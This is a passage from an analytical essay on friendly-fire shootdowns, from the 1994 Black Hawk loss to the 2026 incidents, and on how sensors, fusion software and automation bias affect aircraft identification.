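The engines would have been less useful. In the Army's test, echoes from the Hind's compressors appeared only within 45 degrees of the nose, and those from its power turbines appeared only from the sides, but the F-15s made their final approach from behind.

The presence of two Black Hawks further complicates identification. If the radar could not separate them, it would have received two sets of flashes, about 34 a second in total. A crude count would have been closer to that of one Hind than one Black Hawk. The flashes would have been unevenly spaced, so a better program could have detected the difference if its engineers had trained it on pairs.

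Three years before the shootdown, Dowdy (1991) reported that radar returns from a modified Sikorsky S-55 could be used to estimate features of the helicopter's design, including its blade count. *Characterization of Helicopter Rotor Blade Modulation in UHF and Microwave Bands* (2026) describes measurements on three military helicopters, each of which produced a distinct pattern in a radio signal at the rate its blades passed. These findings make the rotor the most promising of the inputs for preventing this particular mistake, but they do not amount to a tested system that can tell a Black Hawk from a Hind in a mountain valley.

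A count of four blades would have ruled out both types the lead pilot named on the radio, the Hind and the Hip, because each has five. It would not have proved that the helicopters were friendly, since Iraq also flew four-blade types such as the French-built Puma, but it would have shown that his identification was wrong. The reasons for his error, such as the fuel tanks under short wings and the gap in the flow sheet, could not have affected the count. A failed count and a missing IFF reply could have the same cause, because a mountain that blocks the radar also blocks an IFF query, but a successful count would have been new evidence.

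### A camera with the same blind spot

The F-35 has an infrared targeting camera with 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. If such a camera had a one-degree field of view, a Black Hawk seen from the side at four nautical miles, the distance from which the lead pilot fired, would be about 120 pixels long. At his closest point, the lead pilot could make out about 156 separate details along the same length. The camera could therefore provide nearly as much detail from the firing position, and it could keep the helicopter in view for minutes.

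A longer look makes the identification less hasty, but the Black Hawk and the Hind still look alike, even in the comparison views that Stars and Stripes printed. An infrared camera also doesn't capture paint color, the best visual clue the pilots had. It records heat, so dark green and desert tan paint can look much the same.

Whether an image classifier would have made the pilot's mistake depends mainly on its training pictures. A program trained on pictures like the F-15 pilots' recognition slides, which included no Black Hawks with fuel tanks, would have learned that short wings with something under them belong to a Hind. It would have been most likely to fail on the same helicopters the pilot misidentified, and its agreement with him would have come from the same gap in the slides.

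Engineers can break this link more easily than instructors can. They can add thousands of pictures of Black Hawks with external fuel tanks, taken from above and behind, and the program's training will not fade between flights. The program also has no flow sheet to bias it toward Hinds, unless the engineers have built a similar bias into the mix of examples. But they must first realise that the pictures are missing, which nobody responsible for the slides had done before April 1994.

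High-resolution radar needs a similar catalogue. An ordinary radar's pulse is much longer than an aeroplane, so the aeroplane shows up as a blob. High-resolution radar uses pulses of a few nanoseconds, which can pick out individual reflecting surfaces. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* warns that an aircraft's side view looks nothing like its front view, so the catalogue must include every angle. Fuel tanks would add more reflecting surfaces.

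### Fusion and the missing flight times

In the F-35, a fusion program takes all these inputs, groups the measurements that belong to the same object, and estimates the object's affiliation, class and type, with a confidence for each. About once a second, it checks each track for missing information and points the sensors to collect it. Lemons and colleagues also mention an assistant that determines when the evidence satisfies the rules of engagement. The pilot can program the assistant's rule, so its answer depends partly on his own standard of proof.

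Fusion can count the same evidence twice. If one aircraft reports a possible Hind and a second adds that report to its own picture and passes the picture on, the first may receive its own guess back as confirmation. Aviation Today (2018) reports that F-35s guard against this by sharing only what their own sensors have measured, not their combined pictures. Thomas Frey, Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for fusion, calls second-hand information "rumors". The AWACS controller's "Copy, Hinds" was also second-hand information.

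On 14 April, the difference between measurements and conclusions could have decided the outcome. If a data link had sent the F-15s the AWACS crew's conclusions, the helicopter symbols would have disappeared from the pilots' displays soon after 11:21, when the senior director agreed to drop them. If it had sent the IFF replies instead, friendly replies would have begun to appear near the contact at 11:23, five minutes before the lead pilot announced Hinds. The AWACS had its own interrogator and line of sight, so a fault in the F-15s' equipment would not have affected these replies. They were probably the best evidence available to anyone that morning, and reading them did not require AI.

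A fusion program might also load the day's tasking order as a list of expected friends. But if the program needs a take-off time for each entry, it might drop the Black Hawks' "as required" entry, as whoever prepared the pilots' flow sheet did. It would then treat the helicopters as unexpected, and its "probably hostile" label would rest on the same omission as the flow sheet. A better program would read "as required" as "possibly airborne at any time", which is what the entry meant.

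In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, Ralston (1999) says such a program should multiply the likelihood ratios from all the sensors and compare the result with thresholds. These thresholds depend on the prior odds and on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The possible labels are "friend", three grades of "unknown", and "hostile", and in general only "hostile" leads to an attack. Ralston's worked example uses invented figures, but four of its entries closely fit the shootdown on 14 April.

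| Evidence | Probability for a friend | Probability for a hostile | Ratio in favour of hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No IFF reply | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| Visual identification as hostile | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Radar recognition gives no answer | 55% | 60% | 1.1 |
| Nothing on the command network | 25% | 75% | 3 |

The product of these ratios is about 37. In Ralston's example, where nine aircraft in ten are friendly, the label "hostile" requires a ratio above 81. The machine would therefore have displayed "unknown, assume enemy", which is alarming but doesn't authorise a missile. If friends and enemies are equally common and errors are weighted the same way as before, the threshold falls to 9 and the same evidence produces "hostile". In an example where 99 aircraft in 100 are friendly, no combination of readings from the four sensors produces "hostile". The machine's output on 14 April would have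 depended on whether somebody had set the proportion of friendly aircraft from the zone's history or from the pilots' belief that the zone was empty.

The network's ratio of 3 assumes that a friendly aircraft usually appears on the network. Army helicopters usually didn't appear on the fighters' schedule. If the network relied on that schedule, the lack of a network entry should have had a ratio of about 1, and the total would be 12 instead of 37.

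Ralston also adds three mediocre sensors to the four. At the setting where the system correctly declares half of all enemies hostile, the share of friends it wrongly declares hostile falls from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. This improvement depends on the new sensors' errors being unrelated to those of the old ones.

### What the machine's agreement is worth

The running example of the two pilots can show how much depends on that condition. One pilot began by giving the contact a 2 per cent chance of being friendly, and the other gave it 95 per cent. After one missing IFF reply, their estimates fell to 0.2 and 66 per cent. Each then flies past and thinks he sees a Hind. Suppose pilots get this impression from 30 per cent of Black Hawks and 90 per cent of Hinds. The likelihood ratio is one third, so their estimates fall to 0.07 and 39 per cent.

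Suppose a machine displays "Black Hawk" for a Black Hawk 90 per cent of the time, "Hind" 5 per cent and "undetermined" 5 per cent, and that for a Hind the first two figures are reversed. If its errors are independent of the pilot's, a display of "Black Hawk" favours a Black Hawk over a Hind by a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. This raises the first pilot's probability that the aircraft is a Black Hawk to 1.2 per cent and the second's to 92 per cent. A display of "Hind" is equally strong evidence for a Hind.

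But suppose the machine is an image classifier that fuel tanks also mislead, so it displays "Hind" for half of the Black Hawks that fooled the pilot. It still displays "Hind" for 90 per cent of real Hinds. When it agrees with the pilot, the ratio in favour of a Hind is 0.90 ÷ 0.50, or 1.8.

| Machine's answer | Relation to the pilot's errors | Strength of the evidence | First pilot, from 0.07% | Second pilot, from 39% |
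|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black Hawk" | Independent | 18 to 1 for Black Hawk | 1.2% | 92% |
| "Black Hawk" | Shared | 9 to 1 for Black Hawk | 0.6% | 85% |
| "Hind" | Independent | 18 to 1 for Hind | 0.004% | 3% |
| "Hind" | Shared | 1.8 to 1 for Hind | 0.04% | 26% |

If the machine shares the pilot's errors, its agreement loses nine tenths of its strength as evidence, but its disagreement loses only half. (The figure of 9 for disagreement is the 45 per cent of misleading Black Hawks that the machine still gets right, divided by its 5 per cent error rate for Hinds.) Even a machine with the pilot's weakness therefore provides useful evidence when it contradicts him. Its agreement provides very little, although the symbol on the display looks the same in both cases.

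If the machine gets half of the misleading Black Hawks wrong, its error rate in this zone must be higher than 5 per cent. Pilots mistake 30 in every 100 Black Hawks for Hinds, so a machine that misidentifies half of those is wrong about at least 15 in 100. The 5 per cent figure can still be accurate if it comes from a test that used mostly Black Hawks without external fuel tanks. A published accuracy figure can therefore be correct and still overstate how far a pilot who has just misidentified a helicopter can rely on the machine's agreement.

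The table also shows that the first pilot should still be almost certain he is facing a Hind after an accurate, independent machine displays the correct identification. To bring him to even odds, the machine's output would have to be about 1,500 times more probable from a Black Hawk than from a Hind. But he doesn't need even odds to hold his fire. If killing friends is 1,000 times worse than letting an enemy go, he should not shoot when the chance of a friend is above about 0.1 per cent. That chance was just below the limit before the machine's output and is well above it afterwards, whether or not the machine makes the same errors as he does. The second pilot should not fire in any of the four cases. These results assume that pilots calculate the odds correctly, which real pilots may not do when a machine gives them an identification.

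Testers could easily tell the two kinds of machine apart by having pilots and the machine identify the same Black Hawks, with and without fuel tanks, and counting the machine's errors only among the helicopters the pilots got wrong. At the rates in this example, the pilots would be wrong on about 30 of 100 passes. An independent machine would call one or two of those 30 helicopters Hinds, while a machine with the pilots' weakness would call about 15 of them Hinds.

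## Other mistaken shootdowns and the part machines played in them

The rates in that example are invented, and real ones cannot be calculated from the record of shootdowns. But inquiries have sometimes established what a crew had on its displays when it made a fatal mistake. The table compares the 1994 shootdown with four others that official inquiries have at least partly explained.

| Aircraft lost | What the crew that fired believed | What the equipment showed |
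|---|---|---|
| Two Black Hawks, 1994 | No friendly aircraft were in the zone | One brief friendly reply, otherwise none |
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | An Iranian fighter was attacking | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code |
| British Tornado, March 2003 | Iraqi missiles were the danger | An incoming missile and no IFF reply |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | Iraqi missiles were the danger | A missile, at two separate batteries |
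| US Navy F/A-18, December 2024 | All friendly aircraft had landed | An unknown aircraft |

None of these crews changed its mind in time, as expected, since the table includes only mistaken shootdowns and so leaves out any crew that did.

### A climbing airliner reported as descending

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, and all 290 people aboard died. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew had reason to fear an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors.

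Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers that track contacts and control the ship's missiles. The data tapes available to Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's formal investigation, recorded an aircraft that climbed steadily after take-off and sent only a civilian IFF code. The crew reported it as an F-14 and, near the end, said it was descending towards the ship. When the captain fired, the crew put it at about 7,800 feet, but the tapes showed it at roughly 12,000 to 13,000 feet and still climbing.

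Fogarty traced the F-14 label to a single IFF reply. The sailor responsible for identifying contacts reported a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner never sent one. He had set his interrogator to accept replies from the distance of the airport and didn't change the setting for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from the airport. The reply therefore probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and the crew attributed it to the airliner.

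Fogarty thought that once the crew had heard "F-14", the sailor calling out the altitudes distorted them in an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". On this account, correct data on the display did not change the expectation of an F-14, because the sailor misread the data to fit it.

Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway offered a different explanation in *The Vincennes Incident: Another Player on the Stage?* (1995). The ship's computer first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then replaced it with 4131, which a nearby frigate had assigned to the same aircraft. The old number went to a US Navy attack aircraft that was far away and descending. Anyone on Vincennes who called up 4474 would have read the attack aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

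If they are right, the case is weaker evidence that people misread correct data than Fogarty's account suggests. Expectation would still matter, since a crew that doubted the F-14 identification would have had reason to recheck the altitude. But both errors would be of a kind that a fusion program can also make by grouping measurements from two aircraft as if they came from one.

Either way, the display made the error hard to catch. The large screens showed each contact's position and course but not its altitude, which an operator had to read as digits on a small screen. To see that an aircraft was climbing, he had to compare the new figure with the last one from memory. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed Fogarty's report and recommended putting altitude on the large screens. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents, attributes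 many confusing displays to the way armed forces buy software. If operators first try a system in its final tests, their complaints come too late to change the basic design.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, less than half the time the F-15 pilots had in 1994. In that time an officer called out that the contact might be a commercial airliner, and the captain acknowledged him. The suggestion was correct, but nobody checked it against the contact's altitude or civilian code.

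The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and its course would not bring it close to his ship. Of these cases, this comes closest to a controlled comparison, since two crews assessed the same contact with much the same data. The comparison is imperfect because Sides was not in a gunfight, the airliner was not heading towards it, and nobody aboard had announced an F-14 based on a stray reply.

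### Friendly jets classified as missiles

In 1988, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly measured the altitude of Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner the ship shot down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, however, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system gave its crews the wrong initial identification of friendly aircraft.

A Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003 as it returned to base, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared as a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado did not answer an IFF query, and they fired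 in self-defence.

Patriot's computer classified targets as anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of these missiles found around the world, not just those Iraq might have used. The Tornado met the criteria when it began its descent.

One of the criteria for classifying a contact as a missile was the lack of an IFF reply. A crew that saw "missile" on the display and then took the missing reply as further evidence would have been counting the same evidence twice. The inquiry found that a Mode IV reply would have prevented the classification.

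Problems with both the aircraft and the battery contributed to the missing IFF reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. The ground crew had checked Mode IV before take-off and found it working, but the inquiry had no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The battery could query in Mode IV but had no Mode I codes loaded, although all coalition aircraft were using that mode. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. However, they would have helped only if the fault was partial, because a transponder without power could not have answered in either mode.

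The crew had little else to check the label against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little of that training spent on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been risky if the missile had been real, but the F-15 pilots in 1994 could have waited without any risk.

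The US investigation put more weight on the Tornado's failed transponder than the British inquiry did. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation blamed the failure for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and were not negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors and the rules themselves as another. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, but transponders fail, and designers have to allow for that if their system treats a missing reply as a sign of a missile.

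On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) draws on a summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded its path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery also identified the jet as a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. The reports made everyone involved "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same hostile missile, and the command centre ordered the launch.

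They were all detecting the same object, but two reports from the same type of system about the same aircraft are not independent evidence of what it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a battery mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. If the errors were independent, two batteries would make the same mistake about one aircraft in 100 million. If the second battery instead repeated half of the first one's errors, both would be wrong about one in 20,000. The published summary does not explain why the jet looked like a missile, so how much their errors overlap is unknown, but the second report deserved less weight than it received.

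The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, put both losses in proportion. In 30 days Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile. With so many friends in the air, even a very accurate classifier produces a worrying share of false alarms. Suppose it recognises 99 per cent of real missiles and mislabels one sortie in 10,000:

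real missiles labelled "missile": 9 × 0.99 ≈ 8.9

friendly aircraft labelled "missile": 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1

Nearly a third of the targets the system identified as missiles would be friendly aircraft. The actual share of firings was not so different, as two of the 11 Patriot engagements in the war were against allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense.

The Board also pointed out that there were about 60 Patriot units. With 41,000 sorties, that makes about 2.5 million possible encounters, so an error rate of one in a million would be enough for two or three shootdowns. The real number of encounters was smaller because most aircraft never came near most batteries, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure.

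The Board blamed Mode IV, which "performed very poorly", and the weak links between air-defence systems. It also blamed Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The design had its merits, since none of the nine ballistic missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. The Board recommended giving operators more control in future wars.

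More control helps only if the operator has information that the computer lacks. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained by the Army's standards and had the final say. But they could do little more than approve the computer's answer, because they had no view of the wider airspace and only a minute to act.

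The mistake began differently in these cases than in 1994. The F-15 pilots went into the encounter with a false belief, which the missing IFF reply reinforced. The Patriot crews expected missiles in general, but they mistook a particular friendly aircraft for one because the system had labeled it a missile.

### A missing label on USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet whose crew had just ejected, and the second missed. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for missiles.

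Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the jets appeared as "unknown" on the cruiser's displays and that observers aboard believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The flow sheet had created a similar expectation in 1994. If no friendly aircraft were in the air, an unknown contact approaching the ships had to be something else, and that night the obvious candidate was a missile. The Navy heavily redacted the published investigation, and public accounts do not make clear whether a person or the ship's software first identified the jets as missiles.

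IFF and Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, should both have shown that the jets were friendly. Link 16 had failed for about three hours that evening, and both systems had been unreliable for weeks. Investigators attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that they were working.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives more detail on the IFF failures. At various times the displays held out-of-date replies, failed to match replies to contacts, or showed no Mode 5 replies at all. Mode 5's better protection against an enemy does not help when its replies are not displayed. The crew on watch did not know that the system was failing.

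In the earlier calculation, the crew assumed the wrong failure rate. If the system could not show replies, the lack of one should not have affected their judgment. But nobody had told them about the faults, and a warning that the IFF was unreliable would have helped them more than another query.

Other sources of information were also weak, according to TWZ. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The Navy's radar aircraft was having radar trouble. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. Commanders had switched some of the returning jets to air defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain.

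Investigators still held the captain responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found it wrong given all the information available to the crew. They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The technology had offered only "unknown", but the crew relied on it to label any friendly aircraft, so they took the missing label as a sign that there were none.

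The Navy's public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody on the cruiser objected strongly enough. It mentions neither IFF nor Link 16. Yet a senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. Both the human and the technical explanations have support. The crew needed grounds for doubt before they could object, and the failures of IFF and Link 16 had deprived them of two of the best sources.

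(Accounts of the second missile differ. AP reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact. The jet's crew told investigators that they watched its motor burn out and felt their aircraft shake as it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them.)

Automation bias means following an automated answer instead of checking the other available evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot and Aegis to examine how an organisation's policies affect this bias. Gettysburg carried Aegis, so the problem is not limited to Patriot, the Army's more automatic system.

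### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Two recent shootdowns look relevant but have no published findings on their causes.

Three US F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. According to US Central Command (CENTCOM) in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM did not specify what kind of air defences and said it was investigating.

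Press reports are more specific. According to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by TWZ, three people familiar with the first reports said one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles as Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. A video that appeared a few days later seems to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E in a clear sky. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) treats the video as probably genuine, though nobody has confirmed it.

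If the reports are right, the pilot fired from close enough to see the aircraft. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types carry IFF, and that Western air force pilots normally make a visual check rather than fire when they get no reply. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the Kuwaiti might then have "seen what he wanted to see", but the former pilot found even this explanation barely plausible.

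A pilot who wrongly believes that a whole formation is Iranian could shoot down three aircraft because of that one error, just as the F-15 pilots in 1994 destroyed two helicopters based on one identification. TWZ considers it highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times, which would be true if the mistakes were independent.

Three Iranian pilots said in an interview on state television on 17 June that they had bombed a US base in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5s, according to *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026), a report for the defence publisher Janes. They claimed that the raid confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. CENTCOM's statement mentions Iranian aircraft, so a raid of some kind is credible. But the Iranians were in no position to know why a Kuwaiti pilot fired, and their claim about his confusion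 is a guess that makes their mission look more successful.

Later official tallies have added little. Small Wars Journal's *42 Aircraft Lost in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that in May, analysts working for Congress had to compile US losses from news reports and military statements because the Defense Department had published no full assessment. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that congressional data listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire, which doesn't explain why they were shot down.

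On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026) presented the shootdown as a warning about AI weapons and said the general consensus pointed to a Patriot. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that a fighter pilot was responsible. No public evidence shows what the pilot saw on his display or heard from his controller, so the case cannot yet support a lesson about machines.

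Even less is public about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, CENTCOM gave a preliminary assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The crash followed Iranian drone and missile launches in the area. Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16.

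The US had at first treated the loss as a probable Iranian missile strike, according to Lee (2026), in *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz*. Iran's military denied responsibility and said that its air-defence data showed a missile from another F-16. CENTCOM has since confirmed that a US aircraft was responsible, but not that it was an F-16 or that it fired a missile. An interested party's claim can turn out partly right, which is a reason to record it separately, not to discard it. ("Incorrect targeting" is also the Pentagon's new official term for friendly fire. It tells a reader nothing about whether the pilot, the equipment or a controller made the error.)

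### The shootdowns that did not happen

The documented cases cannot show how often machines correct a mistaken crew. When a display corrects a crew in time, there is no wreckage, usually no inquiry, and often nobody who knows that anything nearly went wrong.

An invented example shows how much this hides. Two machines each serve crews that have mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
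|---|---|---|
| Crews shown the correct identity | 900 | 100 |
| Of these, crews that fire anyway | 90 | 90 |
| Crews shown a wrong identity | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, crews that fire | 95 | 95 |
| Shootdowns on record | 185 | 185 |
| Crews that hold their fire | 815 | 15 |

Machine A changes the minds of nine in ten crews that see the right answer, and Machine B changes one in ten. Their accident records are still identical. For either machine, about half the inquiries would find that the crew had ignored a correct display, and half that it had followed a wrong one. The machines differ only in the last row, which nobody records.

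A few near misses become public, mostly because someone had already fired or was about to. Gettysburg's crew targeted a third F/A-18 but did not shoot, and the published accounts do not explain why. In February 2024 a German warship fired missiles at a US MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea, but they failed to reach it because of a radar malfunction, Business Insider reports. Nobody would count the drone's survival as evidence for automation, and it would be just as wrong to count every shootdown where a computer was present as evidence against it.

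The cases can still show what is possible, even if we don't know how often it happens. The Tornado's loss shows that a wrong label can lead a trained crew to fire on a friend, and the loss of the F/A-18 near Karbala shows that agreement between similar systems can strengthen a false belief. Vincennes shows that a ship's computer can hold a correct measurement that doesn't reach the person deciding whether to fire.

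These lessons may not fully apply to a fighter pilot. The crews of Vincennes, Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries thought they or the forces around them were under attack, and that delay could be fatal. The F-15 pilots testified that the helicopters were no threat. A pilot with time to spare may treat a machine's answer differently from a crew that thinks it has only a minute to act. Patriot in 2003 also classified contacts by criteria that people had set, not by training on examples, so its error rate is weak evidence of a modern classifier's.

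Exercises can fill some of the gap, because they produce as full a record of crews that hold their fire as of crews that shoot. But they help only if someone acts on the results. The Defense Science Board wrote that many training exercises had exposed Mode IV's poor performance before the 2003 war, and that it remained "puzzled" why there had never been enough support for a lasting repair.

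## What people do when a machine agrees or disagrees with them

Accident records leave out crews that held their fire because of what a display showed them. In experiments, researchers can count similar decisions because they give many people the same task, decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, and record every answer.

The results are most useful when the researchers also record what each person thought before seeing the machine's answer. Person and machine can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. When both are right, the machine adds little. When only the person is right, the machine can lead them to abandon a correct judgement, and when only the machine is right, it can correct their mistake. When both make the same mistake, the machine's answer falsely confirms the person's judgement. On 14 April 1994 the lead pilot was wrong, so a machine that named an aircraft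 type would have either contradicted his mistake or confirmed it.

### When the machine cannot name the target

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an infantry version of IFF. A device on the soldier's rifle queries a target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. The aid shows "friend" if it receives a reply and "unknown" if it does not. Participants in a simulation had to decide whether to shoot. In one condition 67 per cent of the "unknown" targets were hostile, and in another 80 per cent were. If friends and enemies are equally common, a transponder that fails on half of all friends produces the first figure, and one that fails on a quarter produces the second:

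1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 67%

1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 80%

Wang and colleagues told some participants how reliable the aid's "unknown" response was and let the others work it out themselves. The informed participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) showed the aid's changing reliability on the display and found that the display's design affected how well people took that reliability into account. The F-15 pilots were like Wang's uninformed participants, since nobody had told them how often Army helicopters failed to give a valid reply.

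One way to reduce the harm from a machine's wrong answers is to have it withhold those that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians making treatment decisions. They were right 62 per cent of the time when working alone, 50 per cent when they saw wrong AI predictions, and 55 per cent when the system withheld those predictions. Withholding a wrong answer therefore recovered less than half of the loss. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that people decide differently when a system withholds an answer than when they have no system at all. Clinicians also produced more false negatives when the system withheld its answer, although this did not hold for those who had used AI in their practice before. They may have taken the missing answer as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as the crew of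 Gettysburg took the lack of a friendly label as a sign that no friendly aircraft were in the air.

### Advice from a program or a person

In 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, Horowitz and Kahn taught 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant made ten identifications of partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer.

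The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still undergoing it. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so even the supposedly well-tested adviser was right only about half the time.

Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. Those who had got every practice round right changed 18 per cent after AI advice, while those who had got none right changed more than 25 per cent. People with the least background in AI were predicted to change 20 per cent of their answers, those with a little more 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they learn more about it.

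These rates cover both good and bad advice, so a high rate is not a fault in itself. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing does no worse by taking advice, even from a machine that is also guessing.

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilian participants of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent. A statistical model that adjusted for this difference predicted that, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

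The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as better-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. A reassuring account of a machine's testing can therefore sway people who pay attention to testing.

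The paper also reports that cadets and civilians showed "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice from a program, in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably far too high, because it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and an AI advised them in about 44 per cent of rounds, which makes about 520 rounds with advice of either kind. The paper counts 516. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

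The same problem affects the 8.3 and 18.2 per cent figures, in the opposite direction. Wrong advice cannot overturn a right answer when the participant's answer is already wrong, so if the totals include such rounds, participants gave up right answers more often than these figures suggest. The difference between cadets and civilians may be real, but this experiment does not show how often either group would let a machine correct their mistakes.

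### A machine that disagrees at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, recorded first answers, confidence and changes of mind in a harder task. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images one after another, each for 0.65 seconds and with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

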